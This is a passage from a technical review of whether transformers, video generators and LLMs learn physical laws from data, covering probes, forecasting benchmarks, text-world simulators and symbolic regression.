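The team rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed, because a network that predicts the label 1 for every sequence treats sequences with the same state alike but fails to distinguish different states. The scores measure whether the network's predictions depend on the square, not whether they are accurate, because the 100 examples may fit several labellings.

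Orbital states are continuous, so the team adapted the method. They made 100 small data sets in which the output was a number calculated from the state by a random linear formula, and fine-tuned the transformer on each. They then compared its outputs with those of a simple learner that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state. If it had generalised from the state, it would have given similar outputs for the same pairs of orbits as the simple learner did.

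### A different law for every sample

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force between the sun and each planet in our solar system. Newton's law gives this force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They gave the transformer the true force at 1% of the recorded positions, and its predictions for the other positions were poor.

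In a larger test, the model predicted only the strength of the force, for 10,000 systems with one planet each. The team drew five samples of 1,000 predictions and used symbolic regression to find a formula for each sample in terms of the true masses and distance. They got five different formulas, all wrong, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance.

As a control, they gave the true state to a learner that also has no built-in physics. For each new case, it finds the two training cases with the most similar states and predicts from their forces. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the data were sufficient for a learner given the true state.

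A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions behind the five formulas, and the samples differed only in which predictions they included, so the formulas do not mean that the transformer contained five laws of gravity. When predictions follow no short formula, symbolic regression will fit the peculiarities of each sample. The result is good evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but it doesn't show what they followed instead.

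The control also had an advantage because it received the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from an orbit because a light planet and a heavier one can follow the same path around a star. To compensate, the team included two true forces from every test system in the training data, so that only the effect of distance remained to be learned. They also trained a transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Both bodies move noticeably, so their paths contain information about the masses. The resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

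Some neural networks can do better on this problem. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. Training on text about physics did not obviously help LLMs, since o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave mostly poor predictions in a small version of the force test.

### A board game and a line of squares

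Othello is a cleaner test of whether a model tracks state, because the board shows the whole state. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on 20 million games, recorded only as lists of moves. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time in Othello and always legal in the line-of-squares task.

The table compares the transformer after this training with one of the same design that started the new tasks from random weights. The first four rows give scores on the inductive bias probe. The last three give accuracy on new questions about the Othello board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and which colour has more discs along the edge.

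| Test | Random start | After training on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Five squares: respecting state | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Five squares: distinguishing state | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Othello: respecting state | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Othello: distinguishing state | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Othello: majority of discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Othello: top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Othello: edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Training on Othello moves made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards on the probe, but raised its accuracy on the majority question by 20 percentage points. This can happen because, when every board has a random label, boards that differ by one disc may have opposite labels, so the network has to treat the entire board as a unit. It can get several squares wrong and still judge correctly which colour has more discs.

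The accuracy figures are more relevant to someone who plans to fine-tune a network. They show that the transformer learned something useful about the board from training to predict moves. Across the designs tested, better probe scores went with better accuracy on the three questions, though the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97.

Transformers did worse than other designs on the line of squares, and all designs got worse as the line grew from two squares to five. An LSTM, an older kind of network that passes a running summary from each step to the next, scored 0.78 for respecting state and 0.92 for distinguishing it. An LSTM can easily keep the counter's position in its summary, while a transformer has no such summary and must work out the position from the list of moves each time.

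### What predicting the next token rewards

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks generalise from the set of legal next moves rather than from the state. On the line of squares, a counter on square 2, 3 or 4 can move left, move right or pause, so a network can predict a legal next move without distinguishing between these squares. In Othello, many different boards likewise allow the same moves.

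The evidence partly supports this. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing Othello boards that allowed the same moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards that allowed different moves. When a network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board from the moves got the board wrong, the board it produced often allowed exactly the same moves as the right one.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical explanation in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. Using a simplified version of training, they showed that next-token prediction mainly gives similar internal representations to histories that have the same next token. It tends to keep the representations of other histories apart, even if everything after the next token is the same. A natural remedy is to train the network to predict several tokens ahead. In their tests on routes between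 randomly linked points, predicting two tokens instead of one raised the similarity between the representations of histories that meet two steps later from 0.05 to 0.23.

A side effect of this remedy is that a model can learn impossible shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues built a tiny model of two routes, one from A through C to E and the other from B through D to E. When the model had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a nonexistent step from A to D because D, like C, leads to E. A physical equivalent would be a ball that reaches the right place by passing through a wall. They reduced such shortcuts by adding a penalty for differences between the future internal state that the network predicts and the one it actually reaches.

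### Tokens that spoil the map

An Othello board has only 64 squares, but planets move through continuous space, which Vafa and colleagues had divided into thousands of separate tokens. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that this choice alone could have prevented the transformer from learning the law of gravity.

At the start of training, the network represents each token with a random list of numbers, so bin 3,500 is no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The network has to learn from the data which of the 7,000 bins are neighbours. Without a good map of space, it cannot calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

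Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released. For each axis, they looked for a direction in the network's token representations that corresponded to position, and the best one had an R² of about 0.86. The network had roughly learned which bins were on the left and which were on the right, but it represented the positions of nearby bins poorly, so points on a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

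They then measured how the map depends on the number of bins, using simple waves in one dimension. For small networks, the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. At larger scales more data helped less than this formula predicts, while cutting the bins from 7,000 to 128 helped a great deal. But coarse bins limit the precision of any prediction. With 128 bins across the solar systems of Vafa and colleagues, each bin would be more than three quarters as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

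The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and have it predict numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because errors in the numerical predictions compounded from step to step, so the predicted planets soon crashed into the sun or flew away. Tokens limit this build-up because each prediction is rounded to the centre of a bin.

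The solution was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to continue an orbit from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, models using continuous coordinates outperformed those using tokens at every training set size tested. Without noise, the best token models did better when data were plentiful, as they were for Vafa and colleagues. Training with noise therefore reduced the kind of error that LeCun warns about.

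### Newton with two positions, Kepler with a hundred

Better predictions still did not make the network Newtonian. That depended on how many past positions it received. Newton's second law determines acceleration, and over a short time step Δt it gives the next position r₊ from the present position r and the previous one r₋:

r₊ ≈ 2r − r₋ + aΔt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term bends the path, where a is the acceleration due to gravity, or the force per unit of mass. For the falling ball, the recorded distances of 4.9 and 19.6 centimetres give 34.3 centimetres for the straight-line part, and gravity adds 9.8 to give the 44.1 that the camera recorded. A network that receives only two positions must therefore calculate something equivalent to the force.

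Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the motion of single planets. They then used linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of the activations, to look for the force and for the geometry of the ellipse, such as its length and width. When the context was two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 but the ellipse with only about 0.9, which resembles Newton's description of motion. When the same design had a context of 100 positions, they recovered the ellipse with about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9, which is closer to Kepler's.

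The network with the longer context also predicted more accurately. This is because, in the formula above, an error in the present position doubles in the next one, whereas an ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out many small errors. The ellipse is also exactly right for a single planet around a fixed star, so the more Newtonian model has no advantage in accuracy to make up for its sensitivity to errors.

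This matters for the choice of inductive bias because training only for prediction will favour Kepler here. Newton's law would be useful if a second heavy body passed by or a spacecraft fired its engine, since the ellipse would then no longer apply. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would handle such unfamiliar conditions better.

They describe their changes as minimal and general, but they chose a context of two positions knowing that Newton's law needs exactly two. Two positions are enough only because every star in their simplified data has the same known pull. Someone who did not know g could not predict the falling ball from two positions, because they would need a third to work out the acceleration. The stars in Vafa and colleagues' data varied tenfold in mass, so a context of two would not have given their transformer the information it needed.

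### Whether fine-tuning erases the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, accept that the fine-tuned orbit model predicts forces badly. They argue that the original network contained the information about force that the test was meant to find, but that fine-tuning destroyed it.

They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained transformer. They fitted a linear probe to predict the force from the activations in one of its deeper layers, then tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data. The probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. When they instead fine-tuned the entire network, the correlation fell to 0.05. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the network had evidently transformed the coordinates into a form that made the force easier to obtain.

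Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning hardly changed the early layers but altered the deeper ones considerably. The neurons that changed most carried less information about speed and distance afterwards, while information about mass survived. The researchers attribute the damage to narrow training data. In the solar-system test, every planet orbits the same star, so the network can reduce its error with shortcuts that would fail for other stars.

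This explanation fits the test on our solar system but not the larger test by Vafa and colleagues, in which 9,000 training systems had stars of different masses and symbolic regression still failed. The comparison was also uneven in other ways. Internò and colleagues fitted their probe on 10,000 systems, far more than the eight planets in the solar-system test. They also fine-tuned at a higher learning rate, which means each example changed the weights more strongly. Their rate was 0.001, while Vafa and colleagues had tried rates only up to half of that and had chosen one five times lower. A high rate could plausibly make a network lose what it had learned.

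The probe also did not recover Newton's law in full. The best formula that symbolic regression found for its estimates was 0.1/r² plus a sine term, and it did not include the masses. In a simpler candidate on the same list, the force increases with distance. Within our solar system, the probe did well on most planets, but had a correlation of only about 0.4 for Venus, and its estimates for Uranus were off by about 70%. These results support the claim that the network contained useful information about force, but not the stronger claim that it contained Newton's law.

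Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. Internò and colleagues applied both linear probes and full fine-tuning to networks of other designs that predicted the flow of gas in stars. One simulation, of a supernova, was too hard for any of the networks to predict well, and the best linear probe for its energy had a correlation of only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. This improvement is useful for estimating the energy, but it doesn't show that the network had learned about energy before fine-tuning.

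### What a network contains and what it uses

The dispute is partly about two different properties. A linear probe tests what information a network contains, while the inductive bias probe tests what the network generalises from when it learns something new.

Even a high probe score doesn't show how a network makes its predictions. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the transformer with a context of 100 seems to have predicted by fitting ellipses, yet a probe recovered the force from it with an R² of about 0.9. Internò and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83. The data and test conditions differ, but a score of that size could also come from a network that fits ellipses, as Kepler did. Force, distance and the shape of the orbit are closely related, so when a network represents some of them well, the others are easy to estimate.

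A stronger test would change the activations that represent the force and check whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly. If it does not, the network represents the force but does not use it to predict the orbit. An untrained network of the same design would also be a useful control, because even random layers turn coordinates into many new quantities, some of which may happen to track the force.

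The evidence from Vafa and colleagues is more relevant to the question of inductive bias, because the term refers to what a network generalises from. But Internò and colleagues add that when there are few examples of physical data to retrain a network on, it may be better to leave the network as it is and fit a small model to its activations than to adjust all its weights. In their orbit experiment, retraining only the last layer gave a correlation of 0.65, between those of the other two methods.

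All these probes require researchers to know in advance what to look for, such as force or ellipses. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald studied a network for which the right quantities are less obvious: Walrus, a model from the research group Polymathic that predicts the behaviour of fluids and other continuous materials. They split the activations of one layer into more than 20,000 features and followed them through simulations of fluid layers sliding past each other. Some features played similar roles in several simulations, but only intermittently, and they did not match the components into which physicists usually divide such flows. Walrus also made some structures in the flow too spread out and others too concentrated.

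### Learning from video

Video is a harder test than coordinates of whether prediction alone leads to laws, because the network must also work out what the objects are and where they are. In the best-known early experiment, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformer-based video generators to continue short clips of simulated balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell along a curve. The generators learned the motion from scratch, and the first three frames of each clip were enough to determine the rest.

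Within the range of sizes and speeds in the training videos, the predictions were almost perfect. For constant motion, a generator with 310 million weights, trained on 3 million videos, had an average velocity error of 0.012, close to the measuring method's own error of 0.010. Outside that range, its error was 0.427, even though constant motion is a simple law. More data and larger networks did not reliably reduce the error. A medium-sized generator had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, respectively.

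Kang and colleagues concluded that the generators imitated the most similar training example. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a generator sometimes made a slow ball turn around for no reason. If all the balls in training were red and all the squares blue, a red square could turn into a ball. Further tests suggested that the generators matched examples first by colour, then by size, then by speed and last by shape. This order is poor for predicting physics because colour usually doesn't affect how an object moves.

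The models had more success with new combinations of familiar objects. In these videos, four of eight types of object fell and collided, which gives 70 possible combinations. The share of implausible videos for unseen combinations dropped from 67% to 10% as the training set grew. The number of combinations in the training set also rose from 6 to 60, so the improvement may come more from the variety of combinations than from the number of videos.

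Li, Wang and colleagues report more favourable results in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss* (November 2026). They fine-tuned six large video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a hanging lamp shaken by earthquakes, with no physical law in the training objective. Before fine-tuning, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. Afterwards, the most accurate, Wan, predicted the lamp's sideways position in unseen cases to within a pixel on average. When the team halved, changed or stopped the shaking midway, Wan's lamp responded correctly in 60 of 63 cases.

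The most demanding test concerned a subtle property of pendulums. A wide swing takes slightly longer than a narrow one:

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ²/16),

where T₀ is the time for a very small swing and θ is the largest angle, in radians. A swing of 60 degrees takes about 7% longer than one of 10 degrees. This effect was barely visible in the training videos, where the nonlinear terms behind it made up 0.74% of the squared displacement. Five of the six generators nevertheless reproduced it when the team released the lamp from different angles.

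The video models reproduced the law only if they could first infer the state. When the generator Hunyuan was given a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, it left the lamp hanging motionless in the air. When it was given two seconds of video of a real swing ending in the same position, it continued the swing with the right timing. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish between reproducing a law, inferring the state from an image and carrying that state forward. A single accuracy score doesn't separate these three skills, and some of the earlier failures may also reflect a mixture of them. In the benchmark *Apple-π* (2026), video models did worse when the outcome of one law was the starting point for another, which suggests that they are weak at carrying the state forward.

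The pendulum results do not refute those of Kang and colleagues, because the six generators had already learned from large collections of video and a pendulum moves smoothly. Li and colleagues found that brief impacts were harder to learn than sustained motion.

In *The Latent Clock*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two current video generators, LTX-Video and a smaller version of Wan, the first frame of each of 224 videos of a falling ball. Neither produced a single bounce with the right timing and speed. Much of the trouble arises because these generators save computation by compressing each group of four to eight frames into one unit, which covers between 167 and 500 milliseconds. A ball touches the ground for about 4 milliseconds, so its fall, impact and rebound can all end up in the same unit.

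To isolate this cause, they trained their own generators with different numbers of frames per unit. The share of failed collisions was 30.2% with one frame per unit and 66.0% with eight. Dividing time too coarsely harms the prediction of collisions, much as dividing space into unrelated tokens harms the prediction of orbits. In both cases, the way people prepared the data explains part of the models' apparent inability to learn physics.

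Fu and colleagues then changed the preparation to estimate when a collision will happen, place more frames around that moment, and train the compression system to preserve the ball's speed before and after impact. Failures fell from 28.1% to 4.8% without using more units. The fix works because its designers knew that collisions are brief and that the rebound speed matters, the kind of knowledge built into a structured model.

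## Direct prediction tests: asking a language model what happens next

Unlike the orbit-trained transformer, which was trained on no text about gravity, an LLM has been trained on many statements of Newton's law in textbooks, lecture notes and worked problems, so it should have an advantage wherever the law applies. Direct prediction tests measure how much this training helps.

### Ten clues to a force

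In their small force test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the position of a planet at 450 moments. For ten of these moments, chosen at random, they also gave the strength of the gravitational force, labelled "outcome". Each LLM had to supply the outcomes for the other 440. The researchers told the LLMs that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin, but not that the outcomes were forces.

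The prompt that Vafa and colleagues printed shows how little physics the task needs. At one moment the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the sun is

26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728.3,

and multiplying it by the outcome gives 0.0212. Under an inverse-square law this product stays the same all along the orbit, because the masses don't change. Three steps later the planet is at (−26.04, −7.08), the outcome is 2.909 × 10⁻⁵, and the product is again 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 656.5, so the law predicts

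0.0212 / 656.5 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

Because these two clues are so close together, a force inversely proportional to distance would fit them as well as the inverse-square law does, and would give 3.06 × 10⁻⁵ at the end. Clues from further along the orbit can distinguish the two laws.

Vafa and colleagues repeated the test on five solar systems, and most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression on the predictions also suggested that the LLMs were not applying Newton's law, although its formulas were simpler than those for the orbit-trained transformer. All three LLMs can state the law on request, so this looks like another case of a model failing to apply a law it can state.

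The test mixes several difficulties, though. An LLM that isn't told the outcomes are forces has to recognise the law before it can use it. It then has to write out 450 values, which takes about 1,800 arithmetic operations, and it may take shortcuts. In the printed example, the planet covers only about 23 degrees of its orbit and the force rises by 11%, so a smooth curve through well-spread clues would come close without any law. A bad answer on a system like that can't be due to missing physics alone. A planet that circles its star several times between observations is a harder case, because neighbouring values may differ widely and only the distance helps to predict them.

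Results from five systems and three models from 2025 are also weak evidence about the LLMs of late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with newer models or with code allowed, though one would take little effort and be informative.

Two related tests allowed code, with different results. In one, described in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha simulated 30 years of daily observations of a sun, a Mars-like planet and a pole star, as seen from an Earth-like planet. He removed the labels and told ChatGPT Pro that the data came from a "nanocircuit" experiment. After 67 minutes of analysis and plotting, it had considered a model in which the planet's path combines two circles, roughly as Copernicus proposed, but it never arrived at Kepler's ellipses. Panchekha concedes that hiding the fact that the angles were spherical may have made the task too hard. The false label also steered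 the LLM away from the astronomy it knew, so the result is better evidence of how well it finds laws in disguised data than of how well it uses known ones.

An LLM agent did better in one of the invented worlds of *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark in which agents infer unfamiliar laws. The agent used code and the motion of small probes to work out that gravity in this two-dimensional world was inversely proportional to distance, not to distance squared. But it wrongly assumed that all 26 bodies attracted each other, when only the heavy central one attracted the others.

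### Continuing a series of numbers

Another kind of test gives the model only numbers. In 2023, Nate Gruver and colleagues wrote series of measurements as digits separated by commas and had GPT-3 and Llama 2 continue them, without training either model on the task. In 2024, Toni Liu and colleagues reported that LLMs can infer the rules of dynamical systems from such strings, and do so better when the strings are longer.

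Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, a team that included Liu, extended the method to quantities that vary in space as well as time. Their main example was the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how an alloy separates into two phases:

∂u/∂t = 0.001 ∂²u/∂x² − 2(u³ − u).

The first term on the right smooths out differences between neighbouring points, and the second pushes each point towards −1 or 1, the values that represent the two phases. The team wrote the simulated values as three-digit numbers, with commas between points and semicolons between time steps. Llama-3.1-8B, an LLM with 8 billion weights, received only these numbers and had to write the values for the next time step.

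With only two time steps of history, the model produced the right punctuation but poor values. With ten or more, its accuracy on a line of 14 points matched that of two standard numerical solvers using equally coarse steps, even though the solvers had the equation. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of time steps. This trend is weak evidence on its own, because the total time was fixed, so more steps meant shorter ones, and simply repeating the last row would also improve at that rate. The comparison with simple continuation methods is better evidence, since Bao and colleagues report that these methods cannot explain the LLMs' longer predictions.

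When the LLM had to continue for ten steps using its own output, its error grew as a power of the number of steps and never ran out of control. The Allen–Cahn equation makes this easier, because it pulls a point that has nearly settled into one phase back after a small error. On finer grids, the LLM had to write a longer string, and its error grew roughly in proportion to the number of points in a row. A stable solver applies the same rule at every point and normally doesn't get worse on a finer grid.

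Chaotic systems are harder to predict because small errors grow, and even a good forecast may not use a physical law. *Context parroting* (2025) tested a method that looks for an earlier stretch of the record resembling the latest values and copies what came next. The method was more accurate and needed less computation than several leading forecasting models, especially with long records. Those models were trained on number series, so they were not LLMs, but an LLM's accurate forecasts could also come from copying. Copying works when a system returns close to its earlier states, so it fails for a falling ball, which never passes the same height twice.

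### Does training on text help forecasting?

Many forecasting systems include an LLM in a larger network and train that network on measurements, which is closer to fine-tuning than to direct prediction. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested three leading systems of this type by removing the LLM or randomizing its weights. According to *Chronicle* (2026), they found that the LLMs "fail to convincingly improve time series forecasting" while greatly increasing the computation required, and that randomizing the weights made no difference.

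Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, reply that such studies used too little data and often only part of the LLM. They trained systems built around GPT-2 on 55 data sets and tested them on ten of these and on seven new ones, which included wind, solar, air-quality and traffic series. When they trained the whole system, GPT-2 did better starting from its text-trained weights than from random weights on seven of the ten training data sets and five of the seven new ones.

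In a second design, which kept GPT-2 frozen, the text-trained weights did better than random weights in all 17 comparisons. This exaggerates the benefit of training on text, because a frozen network with random weights scrambles its input. In all 17 cases, the system did better with no GPT-2 than with a random one. The fully trained design is a fairer test, and its results suggest that training on text gives a real but moderate advantage when there are plenty of data. Qiu and colleagues add that larger LLMs don't automatically do better.

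Recent LLMs can also compete without such a system around them. An August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, concluded that the evidence did not show that LLMs extrapolate numbers better than specialised models. Two months later, *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reported a test on which LLMs performed best.

Ashok and colleagues tested models on time series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. In each task, up to five of the system's settings change temporarily, and a measured quantity responds according to known formulas that the team added. After seeing several such events, the model has to predict the response to another. Its skill score is its improvement over repeating the last value, where 0% means no improvement and 100% is perfect. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70%. The best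 models trained on numerical time series scored between 61% and 65%.

Half of the design tests out-of-distribution prediction. When the final event repeated settings from the history, all the models scored between 48% and 85%. When its settings went beyond anything in the history, the scores fell to between −7% and 50%. Linear regression fell the lowest, from 49% to −7%. It is a compact model, but many of the added formulas were nonlinear, and a short formula extrapolates well only if it has the right shape. The LLMs did better but also lost much of their skill. The comparison did not include symbolic regression, which could have searched for the right shape.

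### Predicting an experiment from its description

A prompt can also describe an experiment and give no measurements, so that the LLM must rely entirely on what it learned from text. The blogger dynomight, in *LLMs predict my coffee*, asked several models how 8 ounces of boiling water would cool in a heavy ceramic mug, and then poured the water and measured it. The prompt asked for an equation. Claude 4.6 Opus replied with

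T = 20 + 55e^(−t/1700) + 25e^(−t/43),

where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius and t the time in seconds. The last term describes heat passing quickly from the water into the mug, and the term before it describes the slower loss to the air. Four of the six models that answered used two such terms and the others used one.

Their equations predicted that the water would be between 63 and 71 degrees after five minutes, and between 24 and 40 degrees after an hour. The real water cooled faster than predicted at first and more slowly later. Dynomight judged all the predictions "OK" but none great, and Claude's probably the best. The LLMs made these predictions indirectly, by writing equations that served as compact models. They recalled a sensible form for the equation, but had to guess constants that depend on the mug, the table and the humidity. A few minutes of temperature readings could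 have supplied those constants.

The difficulty extends beyond the cup of water. On *SciPredict*, a benchmark of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, leading LLMs predicted the outcome correctly in 14% to 26% of cases, and human experts in about 20%. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, tops Scale Labs' leaderboard with 25%. LLMs did better on multiple-choice questions than on open versions of the same questions, so part of their success comes from recognising a plausible answer among the options. The experts' score suggests that the descriptions often leave out details that determine the result, and a better predictor cannot fully make up for that.

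### Simulating a world in text

Text games avoid this problem because the prompt can state everything that matters and a program determines the correct next state. Unlike forecasting, they also test whether a language model can predict how a world responds to an action.

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 31 text games about science and everyday life. They gave it the rules, a list of all objects with their properties, and an action, and asked it to write the complete next state. For instance, if a player turns on a tap above a cup, the tap changes from off to on, and then the cup fills with water.

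When something in the game changed, GPT-4 predicted the entire new state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. Its best score was 77.1% for direct effects of the action, such as the tap turning on, and 49.7% for changes that happen on their own, such as the cup filling. Many errors involved arithmetic, such as updating a temperature. People scored 80% on a sample where GPT-4 scored about 50%, but Wang and colleagues drew that sample from the five games where GPT-4 did worst, so the typical gap is smaller.

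Later LLMs are better at predicting what happens next, but fine-tuning helps far more. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared prompted LLMs with small models they had fine-tuned on recorded play. The table gives the percentage of predicted next states that exactly matched the correct text in four of their five environments.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
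|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld (simple experiments) | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld (adventure games) | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |

Giving Claude three examples raises its score considerably in the first three environments. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected wording, because exact-match scoring penalises a correct state that is worded differently. The fine-tuned model, with only 7 billion weights, beats Claude in every environment. A model with 1.5 billion weights does nearly as well in the household and science games, so little capacity is needed there.

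The LLM's accuracy in the three game environments levelled off only at about 20,000 recorded games. These environments are programs with fixed rules, so the LLM used thousands of recordings to imitate what a programmer could write down directly. The study has no control model trained from random weights, so it doesn't show how much pretraining on text contributed.

To test longer runs, Li and colleagues let LLM agents act inside the simulated world and then replayed their actions in the real game. They divided the replays' success rate by the agents' success rate when playing the real game directly. With the fine-tuned Qwen model as the simulator, this ratio averaged 96% in ALFWorld and 91% in SciWorld, but only 67% in WebShop, where the model had to generate the search results itself. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 56% to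 nearly 100%.

The simulator was less reliable when agents behaved in ways it had not seen. In one SciWorld test, when it was trained only on games played by GPT-4o, the ratio for the weaker agent GPT-4o-mini was 49%. Training on the same number of games from four different agents raised the ratio to 81%. A planner needs a simulator that covers such varied behaviour, because it has to try bad actions in order to reject them.

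### Putting a theory in the prompt

Fine-tuning hides what the LLM has learned in its weights. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, instead add theories in plain language to the prompt. Their LLM estimates

P(s′ | s, a, H),

which is the usual probability of the next state, but now also given a set of theories H. The theories might include a rule that water makes seeds grow.

The system improves the theories in a loop. An agent explores a simple text world and collects 150 changes of state. A second copy of the LLM reads them and proposes new theories, and the first copy calculates how probable the observed changes are under each proposal. A proposal that makes the changes more probable replaces the current theories. One that makes them less probable can still do so, with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old, which helps the search avoid getting stuck. The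 agent earns a reward for finding changes that the LLM predicts badly, so it keeps looking for evidence against the current theories.

The LLM was Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Without theories, the correct result of watering a seed was never among its three most likely next states. With theories based on the curious agent's discoveries, it was among them 74% of the time. The gains were smaller for longer chains of rules. For growing a large herbivore, which requires feeding it two grown plants, the figure rose from zero to only 29%. The theories also made some predictions worse. For picking up a single object, the figure fell from 100% to 67%.

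Fine-tuning the same LLM on the same discoveries produced perfect scores on this measure. When Levy and colleagues changed the wording of the game's observations, the LLM with theories fell back to zero on all the growing tasks, while the fine-tuned one still had some success, including 67% for large herbivores. They had expected the theories to hold up better, since a rule about water and seeds doesn't depend on wording.

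This happened because many of the "theories" contained examples copied from the game, which no longer matched the new wording. The search rewarded theories for making the data probable but did not penalise their length, so it left the theory itself out of the description length. Levy and colleagues suggest that preferring shorter theories would favour more abstract ones, and that a stronger LLM would also help. A theory in plain language can be as easy to read as an equation, but the LLM still has to interpret and apply it at every step.

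### Errors and costs over many steps

Wang and colleagues calculate that at their best score of 59.9% per step, the chance of getting ten steps in a row right is 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation has the same weaknesses as LeCun's formula, and it is also pessimistic because many actions in a game change nothing, which makes them easier to predict. At the fine-tuned model's 98.6% in SciWorld, the same formula gives 87% for ten steps and 24% for a hundred.

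The game's own program makes none of these errors. A program for a physical system makes small errors, but its user can usually reduce them by using smaller time steps. An LLM's user has no such control, and in the Allen–Cahn test, a finer grid made the LLM's predictions worse.

The difference in computation is even larger. To predict one row of 14 points, Llama-3.1-8B writes 27 tokens, counting the commas. At two operations per weight for each token, this takes about 430 billion operations. A simple solver needs about ten operations per point, or 140 for the row. A planner that tried a thousand actions for ten steps each would need about 4 quadrillion operations with the LLM and 1.4 million with the solver. In the coffee test, Claude's equation cost 61 cents, but anyone can now use it to calculate the temperature at any moment for almost nothing.

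These savings are available only when a person or an LLM can write down the rules. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends code when the rules are fixed and can be stated exactly, and an LLM as the simulator when the outcome depends on broad everyday knowledge. Code suits orbits and alloy separation, while an LLM suits a shopper's search results or a kitchen where nobody has listed the objects.

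## Law-finding studies: equations and structured networks fitted to data

A computer can search measurements for the unknown rules of a system. Researchers have worked on such searches since at least 1977, when Pat Langley presented BACON, a program that looked for physical laws in tables of data. These methods involve no training on text, so their results are the baseline for judging what an LLM adds.

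### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression programs usually imitate evolution. They start with a population of random formulas. They make small random changes to these, called mutations, such as replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign, and swap parts between formulas. They keep the formulas that best balance accuracy and length, then repeat this many times.

For the falling ball, an early candidate might be d = kt. With the best value of k, 126 centimetres per second, it misses the three recorded distances by between 5.6 and 7.7 centimetres. A mutation that multiplies by t again gives d = kt², which fits all three exactly when k is 490. The contrived term that is zero at the recorded times would lengthen the formula without improving the fit, so the program discards it.

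The main obstacle is the number of possible formulas. Ten symbols can form 10 trillion strings of length 13, although most are not valid formulas. A neural network can improve through many tiny adjustments to its weights, but changing one symbol in a formula can turn a good fit into a terrible one.

### SINDy on a damped oscillator

Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) in 2016. It replaces the open-ended search with a fixed library of candidate terms and assumes the law is a sum of a few of them, each multiplied by a constant. Sparse regression then finds the constants and sets most of them to zero.

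Take a weight that bobs on a spring while friction gradually slows it. Suppose its true law is

a = −4x − 0.4v,

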